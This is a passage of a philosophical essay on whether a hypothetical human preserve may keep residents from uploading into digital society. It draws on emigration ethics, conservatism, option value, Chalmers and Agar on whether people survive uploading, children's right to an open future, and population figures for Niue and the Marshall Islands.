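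The argument is strongest if the woman is the preserve's only surgeon. Her neighbours paid for her training, she knew why, and it will take years to train somebody else. If she leaves next week, some of them will die. Brock would say that if she accepted tuition in return for service, she made a contract. Even if she signed nothing, she owes something, out of gratitude or fairness, to the people who made sacrifices to train her. A government with little money may spend it on training only if the spending is an investment for its taxpayers, so it may claim a return. A graduate who leaves after being trained also thwarts the government's efforts to meet its duties to everyone else.

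Brock's conclusion applies only to governments that are poor, legitimate and acting responsibly, and they may demand at most a few years of service. Her examples include requiring medical students to work for a year in a neglected area before they receive their degrees, and taxing what emigrants earn abroad.

Blake accepts that emigrants may owe their country something, but he denies that the state may keep them there to collect it. He argues that everyone has a duty to make the world less unjust, and that a nurse born in Malawi has no greater share of that duty than a nurse born in Japan. Keeping her in Malawi forces her to bear a burden that luckier people avoid. Blake also thinks that a state has authority over people while they are inside its borders, but no right to insist that they remain there. Even a signed promise to stay would not entitle it to detain her. He allows a possible exception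 in an extreme emergency, if detention were absolutely necessary to secure basic liberties, but thinks a government should never announce such a policy. He also doubts that restrictions work, because fewer people may train for a profession if it would prevent them from leaving.

Kolers finds weaknesses on both sides. Blake suggests that poor countries should deal with political wrongdoing first, which Kolers considers a death sentence for people who have no basic healthcare now. Kolers also doubts Brock's assumption that a poor country should spend so much on training doctors, and points out that the debate neglects "care drain", the movement of mostly women away from their families to do low-paid work in richer countries. The brother's complaint about their parents is of this kind, because he wants a daughter at home more than he wants a surgeon.

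Brock's case is strongest for skilled workers such as surgeons, but this is where the analogy with poor countries is weakest, because digital minds could probably do a surgeon's job, perhaps better. If the preserve keeps them out to protect a human way of life, it has chosen to have fewer doctors, and it is harder to see why one resident should give up years of her life to make up for that choice. Outsiders can't replace the woman herself as a daughter, a friend or somebody's future wife, but Brock's arguments help least with these losses. Neighbours who paid for a surgeon's training could ask her to repay them, but they couldn't ask a woman to repay them for company she might have given. Parents of small children are different, because they have duties that they can't drop by moving away. Sharp similarly says that a parent's right not to associate with others can't defeat her duty to her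 child if no one else will take it over.

Time also matters more here than in Malawi. A nurse who has to wait two years can still emigrate afterwards. If the woman has a fatal illness and uploading would save her, she could die during a two-year wait. Even in good health, she would lose two thousand years of experience if uploads lived a thousand times faster than humans. The "few years" would then be a far heavier demand than Brock had in mind.

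### Humanity as something worth keeping

The brother could also argue that a whole kind of life would end. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He says people may value a thing beyond the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to them. A parent who could swap her child for a cleverer one would have no reason to be tempted. Someone with Cohen's attitude might therefore want biological humanity to continue even if digital minds had happier lives and wrote better music.

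Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers regard humanity itself as something to conserve in this way. The brother also has a special relation to the street because he grew up there, and Cohen's account explains his attachment without requiring the street to be better than any other.

Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a preference for whatever already exists is fully rational in some cases. Economists call this preference status quo bias and often assume that it is irrational. But even a rational preference may be weak. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how far people should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. Without some idea of how much weight Cohen's principle carries, the brother can't use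 it to decide whether conserving humanity matters more than his sister's freedom. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu tried to build a case against enhancement from Cohen's remarks. They thought their version better in several ways than existing objections, but still concluded that it fails.

Cohen's attitude also applies to uploads, which the brother may not want. Once uploads exist, they too are valuable particular beings, and anyone who cherishes what exists must include them. Restoring the preserve at their expense would be difficult to defend.

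Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) explains what the last residents might lose in their own lifetimes. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more children are born. He expects that many people in these worlds would lose heart. A researcher might see little point in looking for a cure that would take fifty years to find, and even reading or music might seem less worthwhile. Scheffler concludes that much of what people value depends on their confidence that others will live after them, including strangers not yet born.

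Life in an emptying preserve could be like that. A teacher may wonder why she should train another teacher, and a carpenter may have no apprentice. But in Scheffler's imagined worlds nobody is left, whereas a large digital society would outlast an empty preserve. A mathematician could expect uploads to continue her work, but a midwife or a farmer could not, because uploads would not give birth or eat. How much the last residents lost would depend on what they had cared about, and on whether they believed that digital minds would care about it too.

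### If everyone left freely

Suppose the preserve is empty because everyone chose to upload, and that every upload is conscious and is the same person who left. It isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* argues that people can upset a fair distribution through voluntary choices without committing an injustice. He asks readers to suppose that society has achieved whichever distribution of money they think fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The fair pattern is gone, though everyone who paid did so willingly, and people who never went to a game still have what they had before. To maintain the pattern, the state would have to keep forbidding such payments or keep taking the money back. A preserve's population is a pattern of the same sort. If each resident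 was free to leave and chose to, Nozick's argument implies that no injustice occurred and that only constant interference would have kept the preserve full.

Cohen, a Marxist as well as a defender of conserving things, answered Nozick in a 1977 essay. He argued that people who buy a ticket are thinking about the game and may not want the society that a million tickets will produce. People who stayed at home also have a stake in the outcome, because what they can do with their money depends on what others have. The brother could say the same about his house, which he still owns after his neighbours leave but can no longer use to live among neighbours.

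Free choices can produce a result that nobody wanted. Imagine a hundred households that all prefer living on a full street to joining digital society, but would rather join than live on a street with fewer than eighty households. If each household expects the others to stay, they will all stay. If a rumour persuades them that twenty-five are about to go, they may all leave, and every household will end up with its second choice. The last to go will have had little freedom, because their only alternative to uploading was living alone.

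People can therefore consent to each departure without consenting to an empty preserve. But the hundred households would do better with reassurance than with a ban on leaving. They could tell one another what they intended, or sign an agreement to stay for some years. A ban would also keep them together, but in a real preserve it would trap people who had preferred digital society all along. Those people would be kept there for the sake of an outcome that only their neighbours wanted.

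Whether the empty preserve is a loss also depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three main positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a painless and voluntary end would not be bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is an additional loss however it comes about. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Consent removes the whole objection only for people who hold an equivalence view, and even they would have to be sure the last residents didn't suffer.

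Others would deny that humanity had ended. In Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If everyone left the preserve, the first could happen without the second. The people who left would still remember their childhoods, speak their languages and argue with their relatives. If the woman is still the brother's sister after uploading, he can hardly say that their family has died out.

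This view is persuasive about the people who cross, but less so about the minds that come later. Sandberg cites a survey in which 35 to 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or language ability, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. That suggests that people who can change themselves may not alter the traits they consider central. But the students were humans answering about themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of what an upload would want after a thousand years of editing itself. New digital minds may also never have been human, so uploads could become a tiny minority in the society that is supposed to continue humanity.

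It would not satisfy someone who shares Cohen's attitude either. Pregnancy, childhood in a growing body, old age and meals would end with the last biological human, and an excellent digital successor would not bring them back. If uploads do count as humanity, much of what Scheffler fears would not happen, since others would carry on many of the things people care about, but a particular way of being human would still be gone.

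### Holding people, charging them or letting them go

The brother might want a law that keeps people in the preserve, but to justify it he would need to show that residents have a claim on one another's continued presence. The value of humanity doesn't establish that claim. A preserve can also empty because people have too few children, and very few people who want humanity to continue would accept compulsory pregnancy to prevent that. Confinement within a border is less intrusive, but it could last a lifetime. The strongest case for detention is that of a surgeon during an epidemic, and even then detention would be justified only until the epidemic ended or someone else could do the work.

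He has a better case for asking his sister to pay or to wait. If the preserve paid for her training on the understanding that she would work there, she can repay the money, and her parents may still have a claim to her support after she leaves. Sharp thinks the right to emigrate is not absolute and that states can probably attach conditions in some cases, such as exit taxes on the very rich. But the payment has to be for something she owes. The UN Human Rights Committee objects even to passport fees that far exceed the cost of issuing a passport, and a charge that few residents could afford would in effect be a ban. A short wait could also benefit her. Destructive uploading can't be undone, and a few weeks to reconsider would help ensure that she understood and wanted it. The wait should be much shorter for someone who might die during it.

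If the brother can show neither a debt nor an emergency, the preserve may have no right to stop the woman from leaving, even if it loses something of great value. *Expatriation and duties to compatriots* (2016), a blog post about rich people who emigrate to avoid a wealth tax, considers a similar answer without firmly endorsing it: the emigrant deserves disapproval, but it would be wrong to coerce her. The woman deserves less disapproval than a tax exile, since she may be leaving for a life she values rather than to avoid helping the poor. Still, disapproval without coercion is a coherent position, and the arguments on both sides support it better than they support detention. The brother may still tell her what he would lose if she left, ask her to wait until their parents die, and try to make the preserve a place that fewer people want to leave.

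## How exit and return keep choices open

If the brother asks his sister to wait, she may have reasons of her own to agree. A destructive upload is permanent, and nobody yet knows whether she would survive it. If researchers might find out within a few years, she could gain a good deal by waiting.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out this reasoning for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, studied projects that permanently destroy something whose value is still uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the model. An owner can develop a piece of land now or in a second period, and development is permanent. By the second period she will have learned how much the land is worth if developed (D) and if preserved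 (P).

If she has to fix her plan today, she can only choose the use that is better on average, which gives her max(E[D], E[P]), where E means the average over all possible outcomes. If she leaves the land alone and decides later, she can choose whichever use turns out to be better, which gives her E[max(D, P)]. This is never less than max(E[D], E[P]), because an owner who knows the outcome can do at least as well as one who is guessing. Economists call the difference option value, or quasi-option value, and she gains it even if she isn't averse to risk.

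The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if the information is valuable and 60 if it isn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. An owner who waits will keep the forest if the information proves valuable and otherwise clear it, which gets her 140 instead of 60.

The same arithmetic applies to the woman in the preserve. Suppose, for illustration, that biological life is worth 40 to her, and that uploading is worth 100 if she survives it and 0 if she doesn't. Her odds of surviving are even. If she waits, she loses 5 but learns whether she would survive uploading.

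| Choice | If people survive uploading | If they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Never upload | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, then decide | 95 | 35 | 65 |

If she had to decide today, she should upload, because 50 is more than 40. But waiting is better than either, because the information is worth 20 to her and she gives up 5 to get it.

This assumes that she can still leave after the wait. If exit closes first, she is left with 35 whatever she learns. If the probability of closure is c, waiting is worth 65 − 30c, which falls to 50, the value of leaving now, when c reaches 0.5. A government that wants its residents to think carefully should therefore guarantee that exit will remain open. Hinting at a ban gives people a reason to leave before they know whether leaving is safe.

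Delay can also do permanent damage, since the woman grows older while she waits. The OECD notes the same problem in climate policy, where a government that postpones action may avoid spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime.

Option value may also matter less than the basic values in the calculation. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, option value justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than accurate ordinary estimates of the forest's worth. Similarly, the woman's decision may depend mostly on how good digital life would be for her.

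She also has to learn something by waiting, which Fisher stresses is the only reason the option to postpone has value. In the example, if the chance that waiting will settle the question is only one in four, waiting is worth 50, the same as going now. If the chance is smaller, she should go now.

### Why survival is in doubt

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides the woman's doubt into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be her. An upload without any experience would be no use to her, however well it imitated her. But a fully conscious upload could still be somebody else, as an identical twin would be.

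Some philosophers think only biological systems can be conscious, while functionalists think any system can be if its parts are organised in the right way. Chalmers sides with the functionalists and bases his argument on gradual uploading, in which tiny machines attach to neurons, learn what each one does and replace them one at a time. If every replacement works perfectly, the person behaves as before and never reports a change.

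Her experience must then vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron or a smaller part would have made the difference between a rich inner life and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage see only black and white while insisting that she saw colours. He doubts that a conscious person could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would probably remain, and that a full upload would be conscious too.

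The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, takes the possibility of fading more seriously and compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to notice what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone whose neurons were being replaced by chips would have no such failures, so if the chips couldn't think, she would have no sign that her mind was shrinking.

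Even if the upload is conscious, Chalmers finds strong arguments both for and against its being the same person as the original. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, there are then two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave.

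Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with an equivalent circuit. He surely survives the first month, and no later month seems more likely to kill him, so after 100 months he should still be Dave, with no biological brain. If he can survive this over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, and it is hard to say why doing it all at once would be different.

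These arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive scan-and-copy uploading, so at least one is wrong. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the case of BioDave by saying that Dave survives as both the biological original and the upload, much as a person might survive twice if surgeons put each half of her brain into a separate body. He thinks a pessimist should answer the case of gradual replacement by saying that the intermediate stages matter. Replacing a ship's planks one by one leaves the same ship, whereas building a replica from scratch arguably creates a new one.

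Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that he cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation into a body made of new matter, and 31% thought they would die. The survey didn't ask about uploading. Bostrom and Shulman are more optimistic, and tentatively propose that an emulated human can survive as someone survives a coma.

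### The wager against uploading

Agar argues that even a modest doubt makes uploading irrational. Kurzweil expects uploads to think, while the philosopher John Searle holds that computers only manipulate symbols that mean nothing to them. If Kurzweil is right, a person who uploads gains a longer life and a far better mind. If Searle is right, she dies and a machine that talks like her takes her place. A person who refuses stays alive whichever of them is right, so Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil should refuse.

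With the values in the example, that would be a mistake, since uploading at 80% odds is worth 80, twice as much as staying. A 20% doubt justifies staying only if biological life is worth more than 80% as much as a successful upload's life. Agar gives two reasons to think it could be. He expects medicine to offer very long and healthy biological lives before uploading becomes possible, so people would have more to lose. He also expects additional abilities to matter less and less. For most people, $100 million isn't a hundred times better than $1 million, and someone who already has health, long life and a better memory may have few desires that only an upload could satisfy.

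Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with an untreatable disease. His wager against uploading is therefore stronger in a preserve with excellent medicine than in one where people die at eighty.

Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might mean death can't guide action, because it covers too many actions. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the bare possibility of death, since the woman could also die crossing the road. It is less effective against an argument based on a 20% risk, which few people would accept for a modest improvement in their lives.

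### What waiting could teach

The woman might learn little about consciousness by waiting. Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter", and Agar doubts that experiments would make up for the lack of one. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the parts of a patient's brain that do arithmetic with a chip, then asking her whether multiplying five by five feels any different. The patient might well say no, but the chip could be passing finished answers to the conscious part of her brain without any thinking of its own. Uploads' reports are no better evidence of consciousness than of survival, because an upload with no experience would go through the machine equivalent of introspection and give the same answer as a conscious one.

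People may become convinced anyway. Chalmers expects few to doubt that their friends and relatives are conscious if they behave normally after part of their brains has been replaced. He thinks the belief that gradual uploading kills people will come to seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right about what people will believe, but they would come to believe it in the same way even if it were false. If the woman waits until her neighbours stop doubting, she may be worse off for waiting and still not know whether they are right.

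She could still resolve other doubts by finding out how accurate the scans are, whether employers edit uploads against their will, and how digital society treats newcomers. Better methods may also arrive. If gradual replacement raised her chance of survival from 50% to 80%, uploading later would be worth 75 after subtracting the loss from waiting, even if nobody had settled whether a destructive scan kills.

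Much of this information would come from the people who leave first. The landowner in Arrow and Fisher's model learns as time passes, but residents of the preserve won't learn much about digital life if they all wait for someone else to try it. Pioneers take a risk that benefits everyone who decides later. That is a reason to let bolder people leave, even if most residents would be wise to wait.

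### The right of return

A right of return can provide some of the benefit of waiting. Suppose the woman is certain to survive, but has even odds of finding digital life worth 100 to her or nothing. If she can't come back, uploading is worth 50. If she can come back but loses 10 by doing so, a disappointing upload leaves her with 30, and the average rises to 65. This equals the value of waiting in the earlier example, and she would judge digital life from her own experience.

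But a right of return is useless to the woman if the scan kills her. The preserve could promise her house, her vote and a new body, but she would not be there to claim them. An upload might claim them in her name, and the border officer couldn't tell whether it was her, a conscious copy or a machine without any experience. A right of return therefore protects people who survive and are disappointed. To protect herself against the risk of death, the woman has to wait, use a safer method or stay.

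Existing law strongly favors letting people return home. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to arbitrarily deprive anyone of the right to enter their own country, and the UN Human Rights Committee thinks there are few circumstances, if any, in which refusing them entry could be reasonable. The committee also says that a country can be someone's own even if they aren't a citizen. A preserve would therefore have trouble justifying a rule that permanently bars residents who emigrate in their own bodies from returning. But the covenant protects human beings, so an upload would first have to persuade a court that it was human, or that it was still the person who left.

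### When a changed mind doesn't want to return

Someone may also keep the right of return but lose the wish to use it. Agar suggests that a radically enhanced person might still be able to protect the people she loves but no longer want to. He suspects that most parents would be as horrified to learn they would soon stop caring about their children as to learn they would soon be unable to protect them.

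Bostrom and Shulman describe how this could happen by mistake. A mind changes its motives without foreseeing some drawback, and the new motives make it unwilling to change back. Chalmers thinks people may survive a complete overhaul of their minds if it happens in small enough steps, so the changed mind could still be the same person. An upload changed in this way wouldn't feel trapped, so it wouldn't complain to the preserve.

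Bostrom and Shulman's remedy is to have an upload's earlier saved states review changes to it. If the woman's upload edited its motives, a copy saved before the edit could veto it. That copy would still have the values that the edit might have removed.

Someone would have to decide which saved state reviews the edits. If each version is reviewed only by the one just before it, a hundred small edits could add up to something the first upload would have hated. That is a reason to consult the oldest copy, but it may also be the worst informed. Few adults would let their ten-year-old selves veto their marriages, and an upload that has lived for a thousand years could object to a veto by a copy from its first week for the same reason. A veto would also be painful to enforce, because the edited version might be happy and want to continue. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies let an attacker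 experiment until they find a mind's weaknesses, so the edited version might even get around the veto by testing its arguments on duplicates of the reviewer.

This procedure couldn't be used to review the decision to upload, because a destructive scan destroys the brain and there is no earlier digital state to wake. The nearest substitute would be instructions the woman writes before she leaves. For example, she could require her upload to leave its attachment to her family unchanged for ten years, and to spend a month in the preserve before altering that attachment. This would fit Bostrom and Shulman's wider advice to avoid making too many permanent choices early, particularly those that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

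### Leaving late, or leaving a copy behind

Someone who delays leaving Earth could lose by waiting even if the exit stays open. Moravec expects the former humans and companies in space to develop faster than anyone on Earth. He thinks any that falls behind its neighbours will probably be "eaten", meaning that others will reorganise its matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. This may be the routine fate of humans who "dally too long" before leaving. He imagines a few escaping beyond the solar system, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, which he compares both to students meeting recruiters and to Faust taking bids for his soul.

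In the upload example, suppose that people who leave late have worse digital lives than the pioneers. If a late arrival's life is worth less than 70, the woman should accept an even chance of death today instead of waiting for certainty. Fear of being late could therefore push careful people to cross sooner than they otherwise would.

Moravec's prediction depends heavily on the lack of law in space. Courts and police could protect a late arrival from stronger neighbours if they were strong enough to control those neighbours. The preserve could also reduce the danger by negotiating for all its residents while it still has something to offer. Anyone who left later would then receive computing power and legal protection on terms already agreed, whereas a resident who had to bargain alone after decades of delay would be in a weaker position.

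Moravec suggests that voters might let one copy of a leaver stay behind, which seems to offer a way to avoid choosing between leaving and staying. The copy on Earth would be psychologically modified to prefer staying, and voters would subsidise the emigration of an "emboldened edition". If the emigrant died, the copy on Earth would still be alive.

The woman may gain less. If the scan leaves her brain intact, the one who stays is in BioDave's position and doesn't get the digital life she wanted. Moravec's modification deals with her disappointment by removing the wish. It also makes her unlikely to use her exit right later, and makes her bolder copy less likely to return. Having a version in each place guards against a bad choice, but each version would seriously consider fewer options than the woman did before. Two unmodified versions would keep more choices open, although one might envy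 the other.

A person and their digital copy might also quarrel. Chalmers finds it natural to think that BioDave, the biological original, keeps Dave's possessions and friends, but admits that if Dave survives as both, it is unclear whether DigiDave, the upload, has the same rights. Agar worries about a different problem, that the copy's powers could grow at an increasing rate while the biological person's barely changed. He sees little chance of a stable agreement between such unequal groups. A woman who copied herself to avoid risking her own life could therefore add to the danger for her neighbours.

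### A reserve against a shared mistake

The woman shares her risk with every other uploader. If uploading kills her because computers can't be conscious, it kills all the others for the same reason. If a million people upload at these even odds, either all of them survive or none do. Each might have made a reasonable bet, since 50 is more than 40, but together they would have risked a million lives on a single even chance.

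Conscious human life could end without anyone noticing if everyone uploaded and the uploads were not conscious. Digital life would look better than biological life, people would come to believe that uploads were conscious, and eventually nobody would choose to stay behind. The uploads might go on to fill the galaxy, building, talking and reporting that they were happy, without feeling anything. Some writers call this consensual extinction, which would require no war or deception. Bostrom and Shulman would reject the premise that uploads would not be conscious, because they think sufficiently accurate brain emulations would be. But if they were wrong and everyone had uploaded, no conscious human would be left to correct the mistake.

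A populated human preserve would prevent a complete loss. If uploads had no experience, the residents would still have theirs, even if they never discovered the mistake. If people could detect the mistake, as they could if uploads edited themselves into misery or digital society collapsed, biological humans could help to start again. If instead uploads are conscious and live far better lives, the residents have missed a great deal by staying, but an open exit would still let them or their children leave.

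A few hundred people who depend on machines they don't understand would be a poor reserve. The preserve would need enough people to last for generations, and they would have to grow food, practise medicine and repair equipment without outside help. They would also need to form some of their own opinions, because if they took all their ideas about uploading from digital society, they might make the same mistake a little later.

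None of this gives the preserve a right to keep the woman. Unlike the seeds in a seed bank, she has plans of her own. The preserve needs enough people to stay, but it doesn't need her in particular. Those who want this insurance could pay for better schools and hospitals in the preserve, so that more people are glad to live there.

### Children who grow up inside

The woman can weigh these risks for herself, but a child born in the preserve may never learn that there is a choice to make. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends communities that run their own affairs in ways many liberals dislike, as long as members are free to leave. He thinks this freedom requires a wider society that is open to people who leave, but it doesn't require leaving to be easy. A woman who would lose her home, family and income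 by leaving faces a hard choice, but Kukathas would say that she is free to make it.

Susan Moller Okin took the opposite view in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), arguing that a formal right to leave means little to girls whose communities give them less schooling than their brothers, marry them off early and teach them to obey. By the time they are old enough to leave, many can't support themselves and some can hardly imagine another life. Okin wanted exit to be realistic, and she pointed out that people who can't plausibly leave have less influence at home. She added that a woman whose community treats her unfairly may want to change it rather than lose it.

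The reasoning about option value supports Okin. The landowner gains from waiting because she knows about both uses of the land and can choose between them later. A resident who has never heard of uploading gains nothing from an open border. But Kukathas has a serious worry about enforcement. He distrusts central authorities with the power to reshape communities they disapprove of, and an authority strong enough to inspect a human preserve would probably consist of digital minds, like Alexander's UniGov. The preserve's residents might find it hard to stop inspectors who think a thousand times faster than they do from taking control.

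The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that children have some rights they can't use yet, which adults must hold in trust for them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so later. Parents can similarly violate a child's right to choose her own life by leaving her fit for only one way of life.

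The US Supreme Court considered a case of this kind in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. A court fined three Amish fathers $5 each for refusing to send their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, to school after the eighth grade. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It heard evidence that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish community, and that the Amish trained their teenagers well for farm and household work. The state argued that children who later left the community would be badly prepared. The Court thought this speculative, and expected people with Amish work habits to find jobs easily.

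Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had considered the parents' wishes and largely ignored the children's. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views. Douglas thought the other two should have a hearing too, since the decision concerned their futures.

*Yoder* is a limited analogy for a preserve that cites it to defend its schools. Amish children see cars, shops and neighbours who aren't Amish, and those who leave join other humans and can find work as carpenters or cooks. A child in a sealed preserve might never meet an upload, and the work habits the court admired would earn her little in an economy of digital minds. She would need to know that digital society exists, what uploading does to a brain, why people disagree about whether anyone survives it, and whom to ask if she wants to leave.

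The preserve could teach her all this without encouraging her to go. Digital minds may be far more persuasive than any schoolteacher, so the preserve could reasonably leave the lessons to humans, including some who had lived outside and come back. Keeping her completely ignorant is much harder to defend, because her parents would be giving up a right that they only hold in trust for her.

Parents who had a healthy child uploaded would be making a more drastic decision for her. If the scan is destructive, they would be risking her life, and if she survived, she could not get her brain back or grow up in a human body. A child who grows up in the preserve gives up a digital childhood, but she can still choose either life at eighteen. Parents could argue that an upload has a more open future because digital society offers many more kinds of life, but a child who waits can still join it as an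 adult. Their argument would be stronger if the exit might close before she grew up, which gives the preserve another reason to guarantee that it will stay open.

The case of a dying child is different because she can't keep a biological future open by waiting, and an uncertain upload may be her only chance of growing up. Parents already consent to dangerous operations for dying children, and doctors often ask the child what she wants if she is old enough to understand. It would be hard to tell parents that they must let their daughter die because philosophers disagree about whether uploading would save her. If the preserve lets them take her outside to be uploaded, it should tell them before they leave whether she may return as an upload.

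## How free exit could empty the preserve

Suppose the preserve guarantees that the exit will stay open, teaches its children about digital society and detains nobody. A woman there becomes convinced that she would survive uploading, and uploads. Her brother could accept all of this and still wonder whether anyone will live on their street in two or three hundred years. That depends mostly on how many children the residents have, how many of those children stay, and whether people who leave come back.

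### Ten generations of small losses

Let F be the number of children per woman who survive to adulthood, and s the retention rate. Two parents have F surviving children between them, so a generation of N people has N × F/2 children. If a share s of those children stay, the next generation of residents numbers

N × s × F/2

The population keeps its size only if s × F/2 is at least 1, which means that s must be at least 2/F.

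| Surviving children per woman (F) | Lowest retention rate that keeps the population level (2/F) |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 125%, which is impossible |
| 2.1 | 95% |
| 2.8 | 71% |
| 4.0 | 50% |
| 6.1 | 33% |

At F = 2.1, the preserve can lose about one child in twenty without shrinking. If it starts with 10 million people and 10% of each generation leaves, about 5.7 million remain after ten generations; if 30% leaves, about 460,000 remain. Neither rate would look like a mass flight to the people living through it, since at least seven in ten children would still settle near their parents.

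If women in the preserve have an average of 1.6 children (F = 1.6), its population shrinks by a fifth every generation even if nobody leaves. After ten generations, ten million people become about 1.1 million, or about 370,000 if 10% of each generation also leaves. This birth rate is realistic, since Penn State gives an average of 1.5 children per woman for the United States. At the American rate, a ban on uploading would only slow the preserve's decline.

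The formula also shows that the age at which people leave matters a great deal. When a resident uploads at twenty, the preserve loses both her and any children she would have had there, but when a resident uploads at seventy after raising three children, it loses only her. If every resident uploaded shortly before they would otherwise have died, the preserve would be no emptier than if they had died there. Agar thought uploading was most reasonable for someone with an untreatable disease, and a preserve where only such people uploaded could last indefinitely if its birth rate was high enough.

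### Residents who do not age

Medicine might stop people from ageing without making them anything other than human. Generations would then tell us little, and it is simpler to ignore births and deaths and use yearly rates. Suppose that each year a share e of the people inside the preserve leave and a share r of those outside return. If x is the share of everyone who currently lives inside, departures amount to e × x and returns to r × (1 − x). These two flows balance when

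x = r / (r + e)

If 1% of residents leave the preserve each year (e) and 0.1% of those outside return (r), the share of people living inside settles at about 9%, whatever it was at the start. If nobody returns, any leaving rate above zero eventually empties the preserve, and the rate affects only how long that takes. At 1% a year, half the residents have left after 69 years, and fewer than one in a hundred remain after 500 years.

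Even a very small yearly chance of leaving adds up over a long life. Suppose a resident has one chance in a thousand of leaving each year. Her chance of ever leaving is about 6% over sixty years of adult life, but about 63% over a thousand years. She might leave after one bad winter even if she had been content for nine hundred years.

The balance depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the return rate or halving the departure rate would raise the share inside from 9% to about 17%. But r measures how many people actually come back, and a legal right of return doesn't raise it if no one is able or willing to return. If uploads can't get biological bodies, or edit away the wish to go home, r could stay near zero however welcoming the preserve is.

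### Two island countries

Niue and the Marshall Islands, two small Pacific countries, show what happens when a whole population is free to move somewhere richer. Niueans are New Zealand citizens, and Marshall Islanders can enter the United States without a visa under a treaty called the Compact of Free Association. Neither group faces an annual limit like the one in Australia's treaty with Tuvalu.

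Niue had 2,088 people in 1997 and 1,611 in 2011, according to Niue Statistics' *2022 Niue Census of Population and Housing Report*. The number then steadied, and there were 1,681 people on the island at the November 2022 census, including 1,564 usual residents. Women in Niue have 2.94 children on average. If nearly all of these children survive, the island could lose almost a third of each generation to emigration without its population shrinking.

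More than four times as many people born in Niue live in New Zealand as in Niue itself. Walrond's *Niueans* reports that 3,972 people born in Niue were living in New Zealand in 2018, and that 30,867 people there identified as Niuean. *Niue as a village of 100*, by Niue Statistics, reports that only 58% of Niue's own residents were born there, or about 900 people.

The island's population has held steady since 2011 partly because people born elsewhere live there. Of the residents, 23% were born in New Zealand and 19% in other countries, including Tonga, Fiji, Tuvalu and Samoa. Some of those born in New Zealand are probably the children of emigrants. It is hard to tell how many people now leave each year because the census figures conflict. They show a slight net gain from migration before 2022 and about 15 more births than deaths a year, but also a falling population.

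The Marshall Islands lost people much faster. Its population fell 20%, from 53,158 in 2011 to 42,418 in 2021, according to the Pacific Community's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2021 Census on Population and Housing* (2024). Its analysts estimated emigration by calculating how many people in each 2011 age group should still have been alive in 2021, then subtracting the number the census found. They concluded that 16,773 people aged ten or over had left, after allowing for arrivals. Among those aged 10 to 19 in 2011, 42% of women and 44% of men had left.

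Marshallese women have 2.8 children on average, so about 71% of each generation must stay for the population to hold steady. If only 57% stay, as with those teenagers, the population shrinks by about 20% each generation. A closed preserve with 1.6 children per woman would shrink at the same rate. The decline could be even faster, because about a third of the people who were in their twenties in 2011 also left during the decade.

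The 2021 census may have missed some people. The Pacific Community says in one chapter that it can't rule out an undercount and in another that it has ruled one out. It points out that births, deaths and emigration account for the fall in population to within 105 people. But it calculated emigration from the same census count, so anyone over ten whom the census missed would be counted as an emigrant. RNZ's *Preliminary census results in the Marshall Islands show poverty worry* adds that the Covid border closure may have exaggerated the decline.

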